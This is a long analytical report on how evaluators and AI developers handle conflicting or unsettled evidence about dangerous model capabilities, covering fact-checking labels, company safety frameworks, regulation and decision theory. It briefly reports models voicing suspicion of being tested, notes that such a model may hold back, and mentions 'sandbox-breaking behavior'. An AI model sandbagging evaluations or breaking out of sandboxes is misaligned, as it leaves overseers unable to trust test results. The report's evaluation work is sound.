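False conflicts matter more in ordinary use than in Xu's sample, where more than half of the claims were conflicting. AVeriTeC's test set has 1,000 claims, about 63 of them conflicting, 62 with too little evidence and 875 one-sided. At the rates Xu measured, the panel with the label would correctly identify about 49 of the conflicts, but it would also call about 149 one-sided claims and nine claims with too little evidence "conflicting". Fewer than one in four of its "conflicting" verdicts would match the dataset, so someone should read the evidence before such a verdict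 goes into a report.

Other systems have also struggled with the conflicting label. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on conflicting claims or on those with too little evidence. Training can help. In *OpenFC* (2026), it raised a model's F1 for the conflicting label from 33 to 76 out of 100 on the QuanTemp++ dataset. F1 is high only if a system finds most cases of a label and rarely applies it wrongly. But a model can raise its F1 by learning how one dataset uses a label, without getting better at recognising conflicts elsewhere.

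Judges can also be too cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence mixed in with unrelated passages. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the judges they tested still decided on 7% to 14% of the claims.

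### Do people agree on what conflicts?

All these error rates depend on the dataset's labels being right. Xu planned an independent check of the labels but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers using the same written guide agreed on the labels for 10 of 20 claims.

The reviewers agreed more often, on 15 of the 20 claims, when Xu reduced the question to whether the verdict should preserve a conflict or resolve it. But both thought all 15 of those claims should be resolved. One reviewer marked three claims as real conflicts, and the other marked two different ones. Kappa was −0.14, so agreement was slightly worse than chance.

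Twenty claims are too few to estimate how often people disagree, but the disagreement here is a bad sign for the label. The claims were part of the trouble. In a separate reading, one person judged nine of the 20 too vague to be true or false, mostly because they had no date or relied on an undefined word such as "secure". A capability claim that specifies its task, standard and date should be easier to label.

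### Asking for each side separately

The method that Allen and colleagues used on medication safety prompts a judge once to verify a statement and once to refute it. Each pair of answers corresponds to one of Belnap's four values. They tested the method on 800 questions with proposed answers, half from GPQA and half from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were right. The judges were six models from 2024 and 2025, which answered without consulting documents.

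A judge counted as abstaining if it could both verify and refute an answer, or could do neither. Average F1 on the remaining answers was about six points higher than when a judge chose true or false. But the two-question judges decided on only about 54% of the answers and took about twice as long.

The figures for the larger models on GPQA show what this trade means. Treating F1 as roughly the share of correct decisions, here is what would happen with 100 answers:

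| Method | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, true or false | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Two questions | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| One question, with 41 answers skipped at random | 37 | 22 | 41 |

The two-question method avoids 19 errors but gives up 22 correct decisions, which is only slightly better than skipping answers at random. It could still be worthwhile if errors are serious and a person can handle the undecided cases.

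The pairs also depended heavily on the judge. In one set of SimpleQA tests, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers, compared with about 20% for Claude models. Claude models could neither verify nor refute about 30% of the answers, while GPT models failed to do either for almost none. The answers were the same, so much of the apparent conflict came from the judges. Evaluators using this method should try more than one model family before reporting that the evidence conflicts.

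Another approach is to judge each document separately. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether each document supported a claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. By a fixed rule, the method counted a conflict if at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. It was right on about 93% of 2,293 examples, and 28 of a sample of 50 errors came from faulty labels in the data. Many of the conflicts were simple, such as two different founding dates for a university, so the method may do less well on disputes about evidence. It also gives an unreliable website the same weight as a good study.

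### Counting silence as refutation

ProClaim, a system for checking scientific claims against the literature, handles missing evidence differently. It can answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain" (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*).

| State of the evidence | Capability report | AVeriTeC | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
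| Good sources on both sides | conflicting | conflicting | uncertain |
| Relevant but indecisive | unsettled | not enough evidence | uncertain |
| None after a thorough search | unsettled | not enough evidence | refute |

The last row is there because a scientific claim carries the burden of proof. Ai and colleagues say that "refute" then means only that there is no warrant for accepting the claim. This makes sense for a database of protein interactions, where curators don't want to list an interaction that nobody has demonstrated.

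The rule depends on a thorough search, though. In a test on 406 biology claims, a model that read one abstract chosen by experts agreed with the database's label 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, agreement fell to 52.2%, and the model wrongly refuted more true claims. For a dangerous capability, the rule would turn "nobody has tested this properly" into "the model can't do it", so the default would be the conclusion that is more dangerous to get wrong.

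### Verdicts on capabilities

Capability reports can avoid some of these problems because their evidence is often numerical. Under a coding rule fixed in advance, deciding whether a confidence interval lies above or below a threshold takes only arithmetic. Each study gets its own label, as each document does in ConflictScore, so a strong result on one side can't cause a reader to overlook the other.

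People still have to decide which studies are sound and whether they test the same claim. The model entry on novices and biology left out the Los Alamos pilot because experts had helped the participants, but another evaluator might have included it. Two people could each make these decisions separately, using descriptions of the methods, before they see the results. A language model could serve as a third reader and flag studies that both people missed.

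The error rates themselves don't apply to capability claims. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, which is why 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are refuted, and capability claims aren't selected that way. Evaluators would need to measure agreement on their own verdicts, including separately for the "conflicting" verdict. One report might contain a dozen claims and no conflicts, so evaluators would have to collect verdicts from many reports, or deliberately include known conflicts, to find out whether people use "conflicting" in the same way.

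## What do AI developers do when evaluations cannot settle a dangerous capability?

An evaluator can report that a question is unsettled, but a developer with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a framework for that decision. The frameworks grew out of what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if necessary. This works well when the evidence shows clearly whether a model has the capability, but since 2025 the evidence has often been unclear.

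### The three frameworks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Who decides | senior executives, with a role for the board and an outside trust | company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | an internal governance body |
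| Main evidence | evaluations, and a written argument about overall risk | automated tests, then closer study by experts | early-warning evaluations and a safety case |
| If the evidence is unclear | no fixed rule | has treated models as over the threshold | applies some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold |

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

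Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. CB-2 compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. All gains since then count, so a small gain over last month's model could be enough to cross the threshold.

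Other thresholds need less evidence because of how Anthropic words them. One covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and a system reaches it if it is "plausible" that the system could carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Another covers the automation of AI research, and Anthropic can count that threshold as reached if it observes or expects a certain acceleration. Thresholds like these can be reached while the evidence about the capability is still unsettled.

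Anthropic can't yet say in advance which evaluations would be decisive, so it asks for a strong argument instead. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy's central principle as trust, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The policy does let the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, veto big advances. For the automation threshold, Anthropic also plans an outside review of its risk reports.

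OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the results. It can conclude that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for individual tests, but the panel judges all the evidence together. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

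Google DeepMind also relies on overall judgement. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations, then "holistic assessments" (Google DeepMind, 2025) that end with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can be broadly released until the governance body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. In its commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the latest version an improvement but calls its governance section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

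### Ruling out and ruling in

Most tests of dangerous capabilities are much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer exam questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one, so a low score is good evidence that the capability is absent, which developers call ruling it out. A high score doesn't show that the model has the capability, because a model may know the answers and still be a poor guide in the laboratory.

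To show that a model has a dangerous capability, a test has to be about as hard as the dangerous task. Karnofsky calls the hardest such tests limit evals. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. Active Site's laboratory trial came closer to this than any quiz does, which also made it slow and expensive.

This example uses invented numbers to show what three kinds of test can do. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, then runs one of the tests.

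| Test | Models with the capability that pass | Models without it that pass | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, when most models find it hard | 99% | 20% | 35% | 0.1% |
| The same quiz, when nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 10% | 2% |
| Full rehearsal with safe materials | 60% | 1% | 87% | 4% |

In the first row, a failure nearly rules out the dangerous capability, while a pass only raises concern. In the second row, a pass doesn't change the tester's estimate. A failure would still be reassuring, but fewer than one model in twenty fails. The rehearsal is the only test that can give strong evidence of danger. Failing it also lowers the estimate, but less than failing the hard quiz, because a capable model can fail a long task for many reasons.

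Once models pass nearly every easy test, developers can write harder tests, run trials with people, or assume that the model has the capability and apply the safeguards. Anthropic has taken the last option for CB-1. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Tests meant to rule out CB-1 therefore no longer affect the decision, and attention has moved to the higher threshold.

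The tests for the higher threshold, CB-2, depend more on people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1, released before Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2, and noted that the finding depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Frontier models come out every few weeks, so the evidence for a threshold that only human trials can test is likely to be old.

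Ruling out a dangerous capability also requires the model to try, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also makes a low score much weaker evidence that a capability is absent.

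OpenAI's assessments of cybersecurity in 2026 show how quickly a capability can go from ruled out to ruled in:

- In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the company ruled out Critical capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find software vulnerabilities and write pieces of attacks, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves.
- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and the assessments of experts.
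- In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated that it met the Critical threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days.

OpenAI reported its unsettled verdict in the August statement without waiting for a clearer one, which gave defenders about four weeks' notice of a capability that the company later confirmed.

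### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic made the first prominent decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. An ASL, or AI Safety Level, is a set of technical and operational measures that Anthropic's policy then tied to particular capabilities. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for help with known weapons, but it said that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for every earlier model.

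The evidence for the capability included a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. The evidence against it was weaker and mostly concerned what the trial hadn't tested. Planning is only one part of making a weapon, a point that Active Site's trial later reinforced.

The ASL-3 safeguards are still the core of Anthropic's protection against known weapons. They include classifiers that screen conversations, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and has security controls that make it harder to steal the model. Its policy now commits it to maintaining or improving these measures.

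OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, three months after its "on the cusp" warning about o3, with ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser, a terminal and a user's connected data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the decision to treat the system as High in biology and chemistry as precautionary. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do so. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and monitored conversations for biological content.

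Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) stated the risk as a fact in its headline, although the article's first sentence used "might". OpenAI itself said that it couldn't show the model was dangerous but would act as if it were.

The precaution then became routine. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI treated its new reasoning model as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and repeated that it lacked definitive evidence. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was treating all three versions of the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards and doesn't mean that a trial has shown uplift.

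Neither company could settle whether its model had the dangerous capability, and both acted as though it did. This was easier at the lower threshold because the safeguards mostly affect the small number of users who ask about dangerous biology. Companies have been less willing to assume that a model has crossed a higher threshold when the evidence is uncertain.

### Novel weapons in the newest models

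Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't reach CB-2. The evidence comes partly from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one of which concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes this evidence from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

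| Evidence that the model is close to CB-2 | Evidence that it falls short |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model | No report, from this model or an earlier one, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | The model overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were |
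| A team of bacteriophage experts produced the highest-rated report so far | It cited literature that was only superficially relevant |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' figure in the left-hand column implies that the model made the work more than seven times as fast. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in the exercise seems to have attempted the task without the model, and people are poor judges of what they would have done unaided, as METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed. The feasibility scores are better evidence, since a plan that won't work can't replace a specialist, however quickly it is written.

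Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what result would have led to a different one. The numbers rise with each model, and Anthropic then judges whether they have risen enough. Without a stated limit, a series of small increases could take a model past the threshold without any single release appearing to cross it.

The verdict on CB-2 has a limited effect on the safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks most requests for help with biology research and passes them to the older Opus 5. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for such work have to apply through a verification programme. Anthropic says that the new classifiers block about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's did and are just as robust, so it is adjusting the safeguards according to how well they separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

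OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, also from November, contains several biology tests that couldn't have settled the matter either way. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their descriptions. In Bio-Probe, the model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another test, it has to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself, designing the experiments, operating the instruments and recovering from its mistakes.

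The simulated laboratory is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, which a model can reach by engineering a biological threat from start to finish without human help. But OpenAI writes that it doesn't "yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning in this test. Without one, no score can count for or against a claim about the model's capability, so the right verdict for now is "unsettled". The test may become useful once there are results from several models to compare.

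OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. They reported that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggled to combine known biology into new threats. This is evidence against the capability, but it supports only a narrow claim, because the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage of planning. A skilled person who worked at it for weeks might get more, and is closer to the person CB-2 describes. OpenAI withheld the details because they might point readers to harmful ideas, so outsiders have only the experts' summary.

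### "Not met" and "met" within two days

Anthropic made conflicting statements about whether its threshold for automated AI research had been met. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, states that the model hasn't reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares. The prospectus stated that Anthropic had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents.

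Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which nobody seems to think has happened. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, defined as two years' worth of progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold.

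Doubling the pace of progress is a high bar, because doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less. The doubled pace also has to beat the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further.

Estimates of the pace fall just short of two.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on "at least double" |
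|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by Mowshowitz from the material on Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 | unsettled |
| METR, for the period since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | unsettled |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the second estimate. Both intervals include 2, so under the coding rule neither result counts for or against the claim. In the analysis Mowshowitz quotes, 32 of 100 repeated fits gave a pace of 2 or more, which suggests about a one in three chance that the true pace is at least 2.

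People who had seen the private data didn't agree either. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for July. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

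Anthropic settled the question by using the word "expect" in its own policy. It based the determination in the prospectus on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner considers the two documents compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction, which seems right as a matter of wording. There is also a good case for relying on forecasts, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed one only afterwards.

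Mowshowitz objects that Mythos 5.2 should count as having reached the threshold, because an interval that extends to 2.28 can't rule out a doubling. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out a capability, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it recorded the threshold as not met despite a similar doubt. The current policy doesn't require the company to treat these cases alike.

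Outsiders have little chance of checking the forecast. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Readers of this determination have only its conclusion, whereas a measured rate can at least be published with an uncertainty interval.

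Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Its policy already describes what it plans to do at this threshold:

- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- run ambitious research projects on security;
- test models systematically for bad dispositions, and test the methods that look for them;
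- publish risk reports on this work, with an outside review.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety and security, and said no incident had prompted it.

A company that rates risk on a scale with several levels can also respond to uncertainty by raising its rating, without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

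### What the law asks for

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The EU code's requirements on uncertainty are much more extensive than SB 53's.

The EU code is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance which risks it will accept and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers didn't bring out the model's full ability and that similar assessments have been wrong before. For each model that could pose systemic risks, the developer must then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to go ahead, describes the margin, and sets out foreseeable conditions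 under which the justification would no longer hold.

That last requirement is close to STREAM's criterion that developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. But the developer chooses its own acceptance criteria and the size of its margin. The requirement helps the AI Office more than other readers, because the AI Office receives the full report and the public may see only a summary.

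SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't require them to report uncertainty intervals, describe conflicting results or state how confident they are.

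It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This gives developers a reason to express doubt. A company that wrote "threshold not met" about an estimate of 1.88 would probably be legally safer if it added that the assessment was uncertain, as Anthropic did. But the prohibition can't make a report informative, because vague statements are rarely false.

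GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both sets of rules. The law therefore mostly requires developers to describe and follow procedures they wrote themselves, and it leaves unclear cases to judgement where those procedures do.

Redaction limits what readers can learn, even when a developer follows every rule. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. METR negotiated similar terms for its review of Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

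## Should a conflicting or unsettled verdict change a deployment decision?

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of a doubt it couldn't settle, but it recorded a threshold as not met for Claude Mythos 5.2 despite a similar doubt. An evaluator could have reported "unsettled" both times without telling the company what to do. The company's decision depends on how much evidence is enough, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should decide this or leave it to the people who use their results.

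### How much evidence is enough?

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists can't avoid deciding whether evidence is strong enough, because they accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves that way.

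Richard Jeffrey accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He considers a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child, so a scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist instead report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each weigh it against the consequences in their own case.

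Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has judged the evidence for that figure good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded serious difficulties with his view. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without probabilities.

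Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that scientists make value judgments before they have a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Some slides were hard to classify, and counting more of them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. An AI evaluator faces similar choices when deciding whether a refusal counts as a failure or whether a partly correct answer passes.

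If values can affect how scientists interpret evidence, they might also determine the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Douglas allows scientists to use values in deciding how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. The entry notes that this distinction is hard to enforce, since a scientist who fears one kind of error can choose a statistical model that tends to avoid it.

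Others think scientists can keep such values out of their standards of proof. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists adopt their profession's standards, such as the 5% level for statistical significance, rather than setting their own case by case. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-free thresholds by appealing to reliability. Levi's answer doesn't help AI evaluators much yet, because they have no settled standard for when a model counts as having a dangerous capability.

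### Does a four-valued verdict avoid the problem?

Rudner's argument starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. An evaluator who writes "conflicting" or "unsettled" does neither, but still needs a rule for classifying results that way, and the rule contains a standard of proof. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, the verdict on whether models at least doubled novices' chance of success depends on the confidence level used.

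| Confidence level | Approximate interval for the ratio | Verdict on "at least double" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 to 2.62 | unsettled |
| 90% | 0.29 to 2.15 | unsettled |
| 80% | 0.36 to 1.73 | contradicted |

Moving from the 95% level to the 80% level raises the chance that a sound trial counts against a true claim from at most about 2.5% to about 10%. Rudner's argument still applies to the verdict, because someone has to decide whether a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a large gain in dangerous skills is acceptable, and the answer would be different for a gain in spreadsheet skills.

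Gregor Betz argues that scientists can largely avoid value judgments by stating their uncertainty carefully, as the IPCC does with its graded scales. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that IPCC authors still have to "translate" their findings into the scale. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) likewise argues that the form in which advisers must communicate makes value judgments unavoidable. A scale of four verdicts is coarser than the IPCC's, so using it requires more translation.

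An evaluator can still meet most of Jeffrey's demand by printing the interval next to the verdict. A reader who finds the standard of proof too strict or too lax can then apply a different one. Rudner would probably have approved too, because he thought scientists become more objective by stating exactly which value judgments they have made.

### The cost of each mistake

Jeffrey's method for making a choice is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In an invented example, a developer has a finished model. Safeguards reduce the value of deploying it by 10 units, counting the expense of running them and the harmless requests they block. If the model has a dangerous capability and no safeguards, the expected harm is 50 units. The example assumes that safeguards prevent all of this harm.

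| | Model has the capability | Model doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Release without safeguards | 50 | 0 |

An "unsettled" verdict is no reason to leave out safeguards. Suppose releasing a model without them causes a loss of 50 if it has the capability, and using them causes a loss of 10 whether or not it does. If the probability of the capability is p, the expected loss without safeguards is 50p, which is more than 10 whenever p is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, for example, the expected loss is 15, so the developer should use the safeguards even though the model probably doesn't have the capability.

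The break-even probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm. If the harm would cost 50, safeguards that cost 1 are worthwhile above a probability of 0.02, while a long delay that costs 40 is worthwhile only above 0.8. This may be part of why companies have acted on doubt at the lower thresholds but wanted more evidence at the higher ones.

The developer could also test the model first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce expected loss if used optimally. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this idea back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

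If there is a 30% chance that the model needs safeguards, a developer with a perfect test would pay for them only when they are needed, at an expected cost of 3. Without the test, the best choice costs 10, so the developer should pay up to 7 for the test, including the cost of any delay.

Real tests can give wrong results, so the next table applies these costs to the three invented tests from the discussion of company thresholds, using the same pass rates.

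| Test | Value if the probability is 0.1 | Value if the probability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Hard quiz | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Quiz that nearly every model passes | 0 | 0.2 |
| Full rehearsal with safe materials | 2.3 | 2.1 |

At a probability of 0.3, the developer would use safeguards anyway, so a test helps only if it can show that they are unnecessary. The hard quiz does this best because a model with the capability almost never fails it. At 0.1, the developer would leave the safeguards out, so a test helps by revealing danger, and the rehearsal does this slightly better. If the rehearsal cost 3 units, it wouldn't be worth running at either probability. The easy quiz is almost worthless because its result rarely changes the decision.

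### When a single probability isn't justified

A verdict of "conflicting" or "unsettled" doesn't include a probability, and experts may disagree too much to supply one. Suppose they can agree only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Releasing without safeguards then has an expected cost of 5 to 20, while safeguards cost 10. The calculation doesn't show which option is better, because the break-even probability of 0.2 is inside the range.

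One way to choose is to take the option whose worst case is least bad (the minimax rule). Another is to minimise the largest regret, meaning how much worse a choice could turn out than the better option. The two rules can lead to different choices.

| Range of probabilities | Cost without safeguards | Minimax rule | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.15 | 1 to 7.5 | no safeguards | no safeguards |
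| 0.1 to 0.25 | 5 to 12.5 | safeguards | no safeguards |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 5 to 20 | safeguards | safeguards |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 15 to 30 | safeguards | safeguards |

Jeffrey considered the minimax rule too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as an opponent who wants the worst for us. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes sensible but said that nobody had explained when. A risk of mass casualties is a good candidate for such caution. In the first and last rows, the choice of rule doesn't matter, so the experts don't need to agree on the exact probability.

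Testing is often easier to justify than either release option. For any probability from 0.1 to 0.4, a perfect test is worth between 4 and 8 units. If it costs less than 4 units, everyone in the dispute should want it, even if they disagree about what to do without it.

The verdict determines which test to run next. If a claim is unsettled because the only trial was small, the developer needs a larger trial or an easier task that more people can finish. If two sound tests conflict, making both larger will probably produce the same conflict with narrower intervals. For example, if one tester records 45 successes in 50 attempts and another records 5 in 50, the developer would learn little from 500 more attempts by each. The developer would learn more if each tester ran the other's setup and regraded the other's saved work.

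For a dangerous capability, the developer should start by checking the 45 successes. If they are genuine, the model can do the task, and the other tester's failures show only that some setups don't bring the ability out. If they came from a faulty grader or answers that the model had already seen, they are not evidence of the capability. Either result would change the decision, and regrading 45 saved attempts usually takes much less work than running a new trial.

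### Unanswered doubts in a safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to a safety case arguing that a model can't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Reviewers first try to refute each defeater, which is a doubt about some part of the argument. If they can't tell whether a defeater is right, the claim it targets stays "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, including the top claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An exact defeater, which contradicts a claim outright, makes the claim false if reviewers uphold it.

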